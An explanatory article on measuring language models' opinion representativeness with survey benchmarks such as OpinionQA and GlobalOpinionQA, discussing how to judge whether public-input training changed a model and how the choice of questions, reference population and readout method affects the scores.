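# Using opinion-survey scores to judge whether public input changed a language model

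## What the scores measure and why public-input training is judged by them

Opinion surveys record how a population divides over a question. Since 2023 researchers have put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models' answers with those of the people surveyed. The best-known set of these questions is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built from Pew Research Center polls of Americans for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). GlobalOpinionQA, from a team at the AI company Anthropic, covers many countries. The comparison yields a representativeness score, where 1 is a perfect match. The score is the average similarity, over many questions, between a model's default answers and those of a reference population, which is the group the evaluator has chosen for the comparison.

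A newer use of these scores is to judge public-input training, in which a developer trains a model on principles or preferences gathered from members of the public instead of choosing them itself. The reasoning is that if the training made the model more representative, its survey answers should move toward the public's. Whether that follows depends on how the training changes a model and which changes the score can detect.

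### How a model comes to have an answer distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An evaluator can therefore give the model a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:" and look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". These four probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are the model's answer distribution.

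*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces an OpinionQA question about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending for education. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% chose a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. A model that puts 99% of its probability on "a top priority" gives the most popular answer but matches the public badly, because nearly half the respondents chose something else.

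Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm goes through a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, their roadmap for models that serve people with differing values, that if three quarters of the writers answer a question one way and a quarter another way, this pushes the model toward the same proportions. Those proportions reflect the people who write online, who are not a random sample of any country.

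Preference tuning comes afterwards. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate candidate responses to the same prompt, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained further to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing. It receives two candidate responses and a written principle, in the form "Choose the response that is more X", and its choices supply the training signal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends the method on the grounds that anyone can read and dispute a list of principles, while the values behind crowdworkers' choices stay opaque.

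Survey scores gave developers a reason to look beyond their usual raters. Santurkar and colleagues found that the feedback-tuned OpenAI models of the time aligned best with liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans, a profile that resembled the crowdworkers OpenAI had described. People aged 65 and over, who were almost absent from that workforce, were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly. Nobody could trace these results to the raters, because OpenAI's production data and raters were not public. Models with no preference tuning also reflected the opinions of over-65s poorly, so different raters might not have produced different opinions.

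### Two ways of bringing the public in

One way to use public input is to write a model's constitution from it. Members of the public propose statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on each other's, and the developer turns the statements with broad support into training principles. In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a looser version of this approach. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, compared their views with its rulebook, the Model Spec, and adopted changes where the two differed.

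The alternative is to change who compares the responses. Much of this work uses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the dataset links the judgments of 1,500 participants in 75 countries to their demographic profiles and stated preferences. *PRISM-X* also reports that the US and UK samples are census-matched, but that the pool as a whole leans White, Western and English-speaking. A developer can correct this lean by selecting among the raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the lottery method of citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 PRISM raters whose ages, religions, education and other traits roughly matched those of US adults. They then trained on that panel's preferences alone. In a second version, they kept every rater but weighted each by the chance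 of being drawn.

A representative panel can still teach a model very little if the responses people compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only produces secular replies, people's choices between them cannot show this difference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. In 60 to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model included none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values at once worked better than sampling from all 21, and the team used that technique to collect 233,319 comparisons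 for a new dataset, Community Alignment. Public input of this kind therefore depends on both who is asked and which responses they compare, and a demographic table describes only the people.

### Covering views, following a request, matching shares

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "representative". The question of whether the city should expand car-free streets, from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose each resident holds one of three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access.

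A model shows Overton pluralism if its reply covers every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Wu and Bodhwani would check such a reply with two ratios. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that appear in the reply, and validity is the share of the views in the reply that people hold. Suppose residents hold three views, including broad expansion and current access. A reply that lists those two and a ban on all private cars, which no resident wants, gets two thirds on both ratios. A survey score cannot measure coverage or validity because it depends on single-letter answers, and a reply that sets out all three positions does not pick a letter. A model might write balanced replies to every user and still put 99% of its probability on "A" when an evaluator forces a choice.

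Steerable pluralism means adopting a perspective on request. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should argue from that priority and stick to it. Survey scores are relevant to this only under steering, when the evaluator prompts the model to answer as a named group would. Santurkar and colleagues, for instance, told models to pretend to be a Democrat and compared their answers with those of actual Democrats. This method works only for groups that pollsters have interviewed and can identify, so it can't test a priority or a role that no survey has recorded.

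Distributional pluralism is the sense of pluralism that a representativeness score tests directly. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over the three positions, the model should give those answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x) for each answer y to question x, where M is the model and H the human population. A model can match the population closely and still omit a view. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, people split 70, 20 and 10% over three answers and the model splits 70, 30 and 0%, so it misplaces only a tenth of the probability but never gives the answer that one person in ten holds.

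If a chatbot's answers matched the shares in a survey, then of every ten people who asked about car-free streets, five would hear that the city should expand them broadly, three that it should allow exemptions, and two that it should change nothing. Sorensen and colleagues see uses for such a model in simulating populations or piloting surveys, but not where a model's behavior needs tight control, as in customer support. They also point out that it would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it.

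Neither form of public-input training aims to match the share of people who hold each opinion. Statements enter a public constitution because people agree on them, whereas the survey score rewards a model for reproducing disagreement. Training on preference data can greatly exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater picks A is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), where r is the reward of each response. A 60–40 split then makes A's reward higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.405/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With even starting odds and β at 0.1, the value Sana and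 colleagues used in a closely related method, the model favors A by about 58 to 1.

So although the raters divide 60–40, the model produces A about 98 times in 100. Real training may not reach the optimum, but it moves the model toward it. A perfectly representative panel would change which response wins, but the model would still produce the losing response less often than raters prefer it. A survey score could therefore easily fall after training, even if the public input were flawless.

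### Three claims that need different evidence

An evaluator might report survey scores after public-input training to support any of three claims: that the training changed the model, that it moved the model toward the public's opinions, or that it made the change the public asked for.

To show that public input changed a model, an evaluator needs a control model trained identically except without that input. Comparing with the untrained model is not enough, because any preference tuning shifts survey answers, whoever the raters are. If the trained model and the control differ by more than chance variation, the input had an effect. Finding no such difference is only weak evidence that it had none, because training can change a model's tone, caution or willingness to explain a controversy without changing its answers to multiple-choice questions.

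Movement toward the public requires a reference population as well. Take the residents who divide 50, 30 and 20% over car-free streets, and suppose the control model answers 80, 10 and 10%. To match the residents, 30 of every 100 answers would have to move to another option. If the trained model answers 60, 25 and 15%, only 10 would. If it answers 95, 3 and 2%, the training has plainly changed the model, but 45 answers would now have to move. Wu and Bodhwani propose a subtraction of this kind for steering, and it carries over to training:

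gain = D(control, public) − D(trained, public)

Here D is any measure of distance between two answer distributions, and a positive gain means movement toward the public. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same sort of evidence in its reward models, which were trained on PRISM raters from seven countries. Each reward model scored every answer option for a GlobalOpinionQA question as a candidate response, and the paper checked whether more popular options in the corresponding country received higher rewards.

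The remaining claim is that the model behaves as the public wants, which is the aim of public-input training. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as a state in which "the LM's actual behavior is consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior". They acknowledged that they had no direct technical measure of that consistency, and they ran OpinionQA to learn how input from a representative sample of Americans might change the model's reflection of American political ideologies. That is a reasonable question, but it differs from whether the model behaves as the public wants. Pew asks people what they think about schools or guns, while the public constitution records what they think a chatbot should do. Someone who wants more money for schools may also want the chatbot to stay out of the argument. If most people feel that way, a model that does what they want will decline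 to choose, and its answers will look less like theirs. Sana and colleagues tested consistency more directly by having an AI judge rank their models' replies against the clauses of a publicly written constitution, without using survey shares.

### A probe or a target

Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and identifying groups they misrepresent, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They wrote that exact agreement with American opinion might be undesirable because a model that achieved it would also reproduce human prejudices. A single answer distribution also can't match both Democrats and Republicans on a question that divides them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment.

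Jo's experiments show that the score is easy to improve deliberately. He trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, directly on the human percentages, and its average distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Adjusting a single setting, which makes all of the model's probabilities flatter or sharper, lowered the distance to 0.17. That adjustment achieved over half of the improvement without any information about which opinions people hold, and an evaluator who saw only the better score could not tell whether the model had learned anything about the public's views.

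Sorensen and colleagues disagree with the restriction to probing, and argue that in many cases developers should try to raise models' scores on measures of pluralism. They are surely right about a model that stands in for survey respondents, since its purpose is to match the population. The case is harder for an assistant that answers one person at a time, because matching the population's shares of opinion is itself a decision about how the assistant should behave. A developer who claims public backing for that decision would have to ask the public about it.

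## Choosing the survey questions and the population

A survey score depends on which questions the evaluator asks and whose answers serve as the target. Most evaluators use an existing dataset, either OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA (both from 2023), and so accept its countries, topics and survey years.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues drew their questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people. Pew recruits panelists by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and it reaches households without internet access by phone or gives them a tablet. Each poll has a main subject, such as guns, privacy or trust in science, and between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each one. The researchers reworded questions that referred back to an earlier question and dropped those whose wording depended on a respondent's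 previous answer, which left 1,498 questions.

To get the public's answer distribution, the researchers added up the survey weights of the people who chose each option. Pew assigns these weights to correct for uneven sampling and response. If too few young men answer a poll, for instance, each one who does counts for more. They repeated the calculation for 60 groups defined by 12 traits, such as age, religion, income and party.

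They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and the developers had tuned the other five on human feedback. All 60 groups resembled the US public as a whole more closely than any model did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's tuned models resembled the public less than its base models did. The table compares davinci, a base version of GPT-3, with the later, tuned text-davinci-003.

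| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.781 | 0.718 |
| Republicans | 0.769 | 0.679 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

Santurkar and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the tuned model putting more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. The order of the income groups also reversed.

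The differences between groups are small compared with the difference between the two models. The researchers list people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services among the groups that every model matched poorly. Yet text-davinci-003 scored only 0.002 lower with people over 65 than with people under 30.

This comparison also can't show what the tuning did, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002. Two AI21 Labs models are a closer match. The tuned j1-grande scored 0.804 with political moderates and the earlier j1-grande scored 0.810, so tuning doesn't always lower the score by much.

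### GlobalOpinionQA

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States. Of their 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that interviews at least 1,200 adults in each country. For each country, they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option, counting every respondent equally.

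The researchers put the questions to one Anthropic chatbot in three ways. In default prompting, they gave the model each question as written. In cross-national prompting, they named one of six countries and asked how someone from there would respond. In linguistic prompting, they translated the question into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. That similarity was only relative to other populations, and on one question the model was about 40 percentage points away from Americans. The question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

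Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers toward those of people in that country, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. Translating the questions had little effect. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians.

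Anthropic had already included principles in this model's constitution that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The results show that such principles don't guarantee a global spread of answers. It's unclear whether the principles helped, because the researchers had no control model trained without them. Durmus and colleagues suggested that future work use the dataset to measure the effect of adding more inclusive principles or recruiting more varied raters.

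### Results on newer models

Developers have long since replaced the models in both papers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran OpinionQA on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It scored 0.688 with the public as a whole, 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. The last two figures are slightly below those of text-davinci-003, so a far more capable model came no closer to American opinion. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which used Pew panel data, argues that base models are still the better choice for simulating opinions through generated text.

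The tilt toward the United States also persists. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with World Values Survey respondents in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company but did not match China especially well. It matched the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, and Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst.

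In 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that prompting a model in a country's language did not necessarily bring its answers closer to that country's opinions. Liu and colleagues later got a closer match this way in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. Newer models may explain the difference, but so may the method, since Liu and colleagues had the models write out percentages, while Durmus and colleagues read token probabilities.

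Results from late 2026 depend heavily on what the researchers asked the model to do. A current model can apparently estimate a population's opinions well and still answer quite unlike that population. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how groups of people had answered newly released surveys, and on average misplaced only about 6% of the answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models answer as 640 different personas. Their combined answers were 23 to 31 percentage points away from the real population's, and GPT-6-sol, at 31, was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

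### A whole population or its parts

A country's average can hide large errors about the people in it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with a question that has two options, A and B, and a population made up of two equal groups. In the first group 80% choose A, and in the second 20% do. Now suppose that a model, steered to answer as each group in turn, gets them the wrong way round:

| | People who choose A | Model's probability of A | Distance |
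|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The distance is total variation, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. For the first group it is ½(|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6. The model's average matches the population exactly, even though the model is badly wrong about every group.

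Looking only at the whole population can also miss an improvement. Suppose the control model makes this mistake and public-input training corrects it. The distance for each group falls from 0.6 to 0, but the distance for the whole population is 0 both before and after, so an evaluator who looked only at the latter would report that the training had done nothing. Default answers can't show the correction either, because without steering the model gives a single distribution. If that distribution is 50–50, its distance from each group is 0.3, regardless of how much the model has learned about them.

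Wu and Bodhwani offer their example as a mathematical possibility, and real errors are usually less extreme. Models commonly treat a group as if it were the whole nation. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* examined 382 differences between groups that were too large to be sampling noise, and the two Claude models gave exactly the national figure for 14 to 20% of them. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found a similar weakness with the European Social Survey, where models relied on assumptions about the respondent's country.

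Training can also move errors from one group to another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested small models from the United States, Poland and China on 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. They then trained the Polish model, Bielik, on survey data from the five groups it matched worst. Its measured error fell by 16.8%, and it improved on all five. But elderly Chinese people replaced Americans among the worst-matched groups, and none of the original five remained there. A developer who gathered input from Americans and tested only American groups would miss such a shift.

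Narrower groups would reveal more, but a survey soon has too few respondents in each. If an evaluator divides 1,200 respondents into 21 equal groups, each has about 57 members. An answer chosen by half of a group has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, which is larger than many of the changes an evaluator might hope to find. It makes sense to report results for the whole population and for a few large groups chosen before the evaluator sees the results.

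A population's score also depends on how evenly its answers are spread. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its own answers evenly will match them without knowing anything about Mongolia. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gives this explanation for a result that surprised the same researchers in 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched Mongolia well and they suggested that it might have picked up Mongolian views from regional media. In the 2026 paper, Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions for OLMo 3.1, an open model trained on virtually no Mongolian text.

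### Which questions to keep

Some survey questions make little sense for a language model. One OpinionQA poll asks gun owners how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded, and another asks people how far they trust their spouse with money. A model has neither guns nor a spouse, so an evaluator can learn nothing about its opinions from a match with the public on these questions. Liu and colleagues (2025) kept 144 of 259 questions after removing, among others, those that required personal experience or had factual answers.

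The mix of topics also affects the score, which is an average over questions. OpinionQA has 155 questions on gender attitudes, 19 on immigration and 4 on abortion, so a model could completely change its answers on abortion with little effect on its overall score. The mix can also change which group a model seems to favor. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, which was closest to liberals overall, was closest to conservatives on religion.

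An evaluator can miss a change by choosing the wrong poll. Graham and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on right-leaning answers to the same questions, then measured how much closer each copy was to Democrats than to Republicans. The two copies differed by 0.14 on the economic inequality poll but by only 0.01 on the trust in science poll. An evaluator who had used only the trust in science poll would have concluded that the training made almost no difference.

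Many researchers keep only contentious questions. Santurkar and colleagues tested steering on 500 questions on which groups often disagree, and *Speak vs. Know* uses 100 such questions from OpinionQA and 100 from GlobalOpinionQA. A model can score well on a question where everyone agrees without knowing anything about the groups, so contentious questions make it easier to tell whether the model can distinguish one group from another. But a question can divide the country without dividing the parties. If Democrats and Republicans both split 50–50, a filter that looks for disagreement between groups will remove the question, even though an evaluator who wants to know whether a model reflects disagreement among the public would want to keep it.

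The choice of questions can reverse the ranking of two models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested open models on GlobalOpinionQA and on VITAL, a subset of its health and environment questions on which people disagree. Over all the questions, Mistral-7B was closer to the human answers than Qwen3-14B, with a distance of 0.322 against 0.408. On VITAL, Qwen3-14B was closer, at 0.341 against 0.365. These results can't separate the effect of topic from that of disagreement, because VITAL differs from the full set in both. Since the ranking can reverse, an evaluator should report results for the full set alongside those for any subset.

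The version of GlobalOpinionQA that Wu and colleagues used covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries, but each question has answers from only about 14 countries on average (28,763 combinations of a country and a question in total). Two countries' scores may therefore be based on largely different questions, so an evaluator comparing them should use only the questions that people in both countries answered. This problem does not arise when a trained model and its control are scored against the same country on the same questions.

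### How old the answers are

OpinionQA's survey responses date from 2017 to 2021, and some of the questions are now dated. One begins "Since President Trump was elected", which referred to the 2016 election when Pew asked it but could now refer to the 2024 one. Another asks about restrictions on public activity during the coronavirus outbreak. Researchers still use these polls. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a Pew poll from September 2019. It took some of its respondent profiles from 2019 census data to match the year of the poll, but the models were trained on much newer text.

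Old survey answers probably make current models look less representative than they are. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three successive waves of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions asked in all three, and both models matched the latest wave best. This pattern may not hold everywhere, because the researchers included only countries whose opinions the models already matched about as well as the average of all countries did.

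A model trained on recent public input can score worse against an old survey because public opinion has changed since the survey was taken. Suppose 40% of Americans agreed with a statement in 2019 and 60% agree today. The control model agrees 45% of the time, and a model trained on this year's public input agrees 58% of the time. Training has increased the distance from the 2019 poll from 5 points to 18, but reduced the distance from a poll taken today from 15 points to 2. Using the 2019 poll for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, since only one of them was trained on people's present views.

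New surveys avoid this problem, and their published results are less likely to be in a model's training data. However, new surveys cost money, and their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A reasonable compromise is to ask a sample of today's public some of the old questions and see which answers have changed.

### Matching the reference population to the people who gave the input

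Wu and Bodhwani argue that anyone making a claim about pluralism must state whose preferences define success. A developer that trains a model on public input has partly settled this by choosing whom to ask. If the claim is that the input moved the model toward the public, the reference population should be the public that gave the input.

On the democracy question, an evaluator who used American data could miss the effect of training a model on input from Russians. The Anthropic model, used here as the control, gives 1.35% to "a strong economy". If a developer trained it on input from Russians and the figure rose to 80%, the distance from Russian opinion would fall from about 82 points to 3, treating all other answers as one option. The training would have worked almost perfectly. But the distance from American opinion would fall only from about 40 points to 39, because the model would have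 moved from well below the American figure to well above it.

An evaluator can also credit public input for a gain it did not cause. Suppose the developer trains on input from Americans and the figure rises from 1.35% to 41.2%. The model now matches Americans, but it has also moved 40 points closer to Russians and Turks, who gave no input. Any training that made the model less certain would have brought it closer to all three. To show that the Americans' input caused the gain, the evaluator should measure the gain for several populations and check that it is largest for Americans.

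The match between the survey's respondents and the people who gave input varies. Huang and colleagues, who took their input from Americans, at least tested their model on an American dataset. OpenAI's participants came from around the world, so OpinionQA would be the wrong reference for changes based on their views. GlobalOpinionQA would be better if the evaluator weighted its countries to reflect where the participants lived.

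A chatbot's opinions matter to everyone who uses it, so it is fair to judge the finished model against the opinions of its users, wherever they live. A developer who asks only Americans may well fail that test, but the fault would lie in the choice of participants and would not show that the training had ignored them. Whether the model represents its users and whether the training followed the participants' input therefore need separate scores.

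Even within one country, the participants may differ from the public they are supposed to represent. The simplest way to account for this is to have them answer the survey questions when they give their input. The evaluator can then measure how far the model's answers are from the participants' answers and from the nation's. If the model moves toward the participants but away from the nation, the training worked as intended, but the developer recruited people who don't represent the nation.

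## Reading an answer distribution from a model

The survey supplies the public's answer distribution, but the evaluator must get the model's. Researchers do so in four main ways, and the choice can affect the score more than the training under test does. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured how far GPT-4's answers were from those of human groups. The average distance was 0.550 when they used the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the option letters and 0.229 when it wrote out percentages.

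### Four readouts

The log-probability readout, which Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues used, rescales the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1. The model's interface usually reports logarithms, so the calculation is

p(A) = e^(ℓ_A) / (e^(ℓ_A) + e^(ℓ_B) + …)

Here ℓ_A is the log-probability of the token "A". The division can hide how little probability the model gave to the valid answers. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, and spreads the other 0.60 over words that could begin a sentence, such as "I" or "As". After rescaling, A gets 75% and B gets 25%, although the model would start with A or B only 40% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check the total probability of the valid answers before rescaling. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.90 and excludes cases below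 it from any analysis that needs a full distribution.

Many questions in the World Values Survey use a scale from 1 to 10, and some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". For these models, the probability of the token "1" includes the probability of answering 10. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* calculates the probability of 10 by multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability of "0" given "1", and counts a single digit as an answer only if the response ends there.

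In repeated sampling, the evaluator asks the same question many times in separate conversations and counts the answers. If the model replies with just a letter, this estimates the same probabilities as the log-probability readout. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared the two on World Values Survey questions, with 100 responses per question, and found that they agreed closely. But the first token does not always match the answer a model goes on to write, and the two readouts then differ.

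Repeated sampling is slow and noisy. With 100 responses, the estimated share for an option that the model chooses half the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used only five responses per question, so it could measure each option's share only in steps of 20 points. It also set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors probable tokens, to 0.7. At 1, sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token. A setting of 0.7 turns a 60–40 split into about 64–36, so an evaluator who wants the model's own distribution should sample at 1.

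A quicker way to get many answers is to ask for them all at once. Meister and colleagues told models to write a sequence of 30 answers that members of a group might give, such as "ABBBAABDDB...", and counted the letters. These answers are not independent, because the model conditions each letter on the earlier ones. Thirty letters also give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the real human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average.

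The last readout is the verbalized distribution. The evaluator asks the model how a group would answer, and the model writes a percentage for each option. This needs only one response and no access to token probabilities, but it changes the task, because the model estimates other people's answers instead of answering the survey question itself.

### How much the readout matters

Meister and colleagues first tried the readouts on a case with a known right answer. They told GPT-4 to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability p. The probability it assigned to the token "H" was far from p, but the results were much closer when it wrote 30 flips or stated the chance of heads. The stated chance is weak evidence, since the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt. The 30 flips are more informative because they show that a model can produce a reasonable mix of answers within one response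 even when its probabilities for a single flip are badly off.

They then tested five models on three sets of questions:

- **OpinionQA:** 100 of the contentious questions, with the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- **GlobalOpinionQA:** 100 questions on which countries disagreed strongly.
- **NYT Book Opinions:** a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. Each book had only about 18 ratings per group, so the human distributions are themselves rough estimates.

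In persona steering, the researchers asked the model to simulate an answer from a group, such as Democrats. In few-shot steering, they also showed it how that group had answered five similar questions. The table gives the total variation distance (lower is better), averaged over both methods and all three datasets. The uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability, scored 0.363.

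| Model | Log-probability | Log-probability with fitted temperature | Sequence of 30 | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | not available | not available | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku (2024) | not available | not available | 0.309 | 0.254 |

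All three models for which the researchers could get a log-probability figure did worse than the uniform baseline on that readout, but every model beat the baseline on the other two main readouts. An evaluator would therefore conclude that GPT-4 represented these groups worse than an answerer that knew nothing about them if they used log-probabilities, but better if they asked it for percentages.

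The fitted-temperature column helps explain this. The researchers flattened each model's probabilities by whatever amount brought them closest to the human answers, and GPT-4's distance halved. Much of its error therefore came from putting too much probability on its top answer. Because the adjustment uses the human answers, the adjusted distance is useful for diagnosing error but is not a fair score. Llama's distance barely improved, which is odd, because enough flattening should bring any model to the uniform baseline's 0.363. Either the search for the best temperature stopped too early or some options had a recorded probability of zero, which no temperature can raise.

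Even the best verbalized distributions were not very accurate. Crowdworkers' guesses of how groups had answered the OpinionQA and book questions were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Personas also produced stereotypes. Models steered to answer as Democrats answered that they were "very unlikely" to read a book 13% of the time, compared with 33% of the ratings by actual Democrats. The five example questions greatly reduced this error.

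Representativeness scores use default answers, so the results without steering matter most for judging training. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's distance was 0.714 by log-probability and 0.400 verbalized. The uniform baseline scored 0.381, and only one unsteered result, Claude Haiku's sequence of 30, beat it. When the prompt named a group, GPT-4's verbalized distance fell to 0.181. GPT-4 could estimate these groups' opinions fairly well, but its default answers showed little of that ability.

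### The gap between stating and simulating

Meister and colleagues call the difference between what a model can state and what it can act out the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They define it as

gap = D(sequence) / D(verbalized) − 1

where D is the average total variation distance from the human answers. For GPT-4 this is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. The gap ranged from 9.17% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 43.63% for Claude Opus. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest because it was the worst of the five at stating the distribution, and it was not much worse at simulating it. Some of the gap also comes from the readout, since 30 letters would miss the target a little even if the model sampled perfectly. If the formula used log-probabilities in place of the sequence, GPT-4's gap would be about 140%.

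Later work found a more extreme version of the same problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. They also had it answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 personas, and the distance between the combined answers and the public's was 0.46. When they instead asked the model once for the public's percentages, the distance was 0.22. Giving the personas the traits of actual Pew respondents didn't help. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to name one travel destination produced only 2 different places, while a single distribution written out by the model covered 35.

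The gap persists in more recent models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on economic games and a personality questionnaire. They got the simulated distribution by having the model predict people's answers one at a time and pooling the predictions, and the verbalized one by asking a single question about the whole population. They compared the two on nine tasks, including one where the model predicted how people of a given age, race and gender had answered an item on a five-point scale. The table shows the Wasserstein distance for that task in scale points, which depends on both how many answers would have to move and how far.

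| Model | Simulated | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Most general-purpose models were more accurate on average when they stated the distribution than when they simulated answers, though not on every task. When Claude Opus 5 estimated people's ages from their personality scores, its simulated distribution was more accurate. The usual fault in the simulated answers was too little variety. Across the nine tasks, the spread of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 0.53 times the human spread, even though its averages were close to the human ones.

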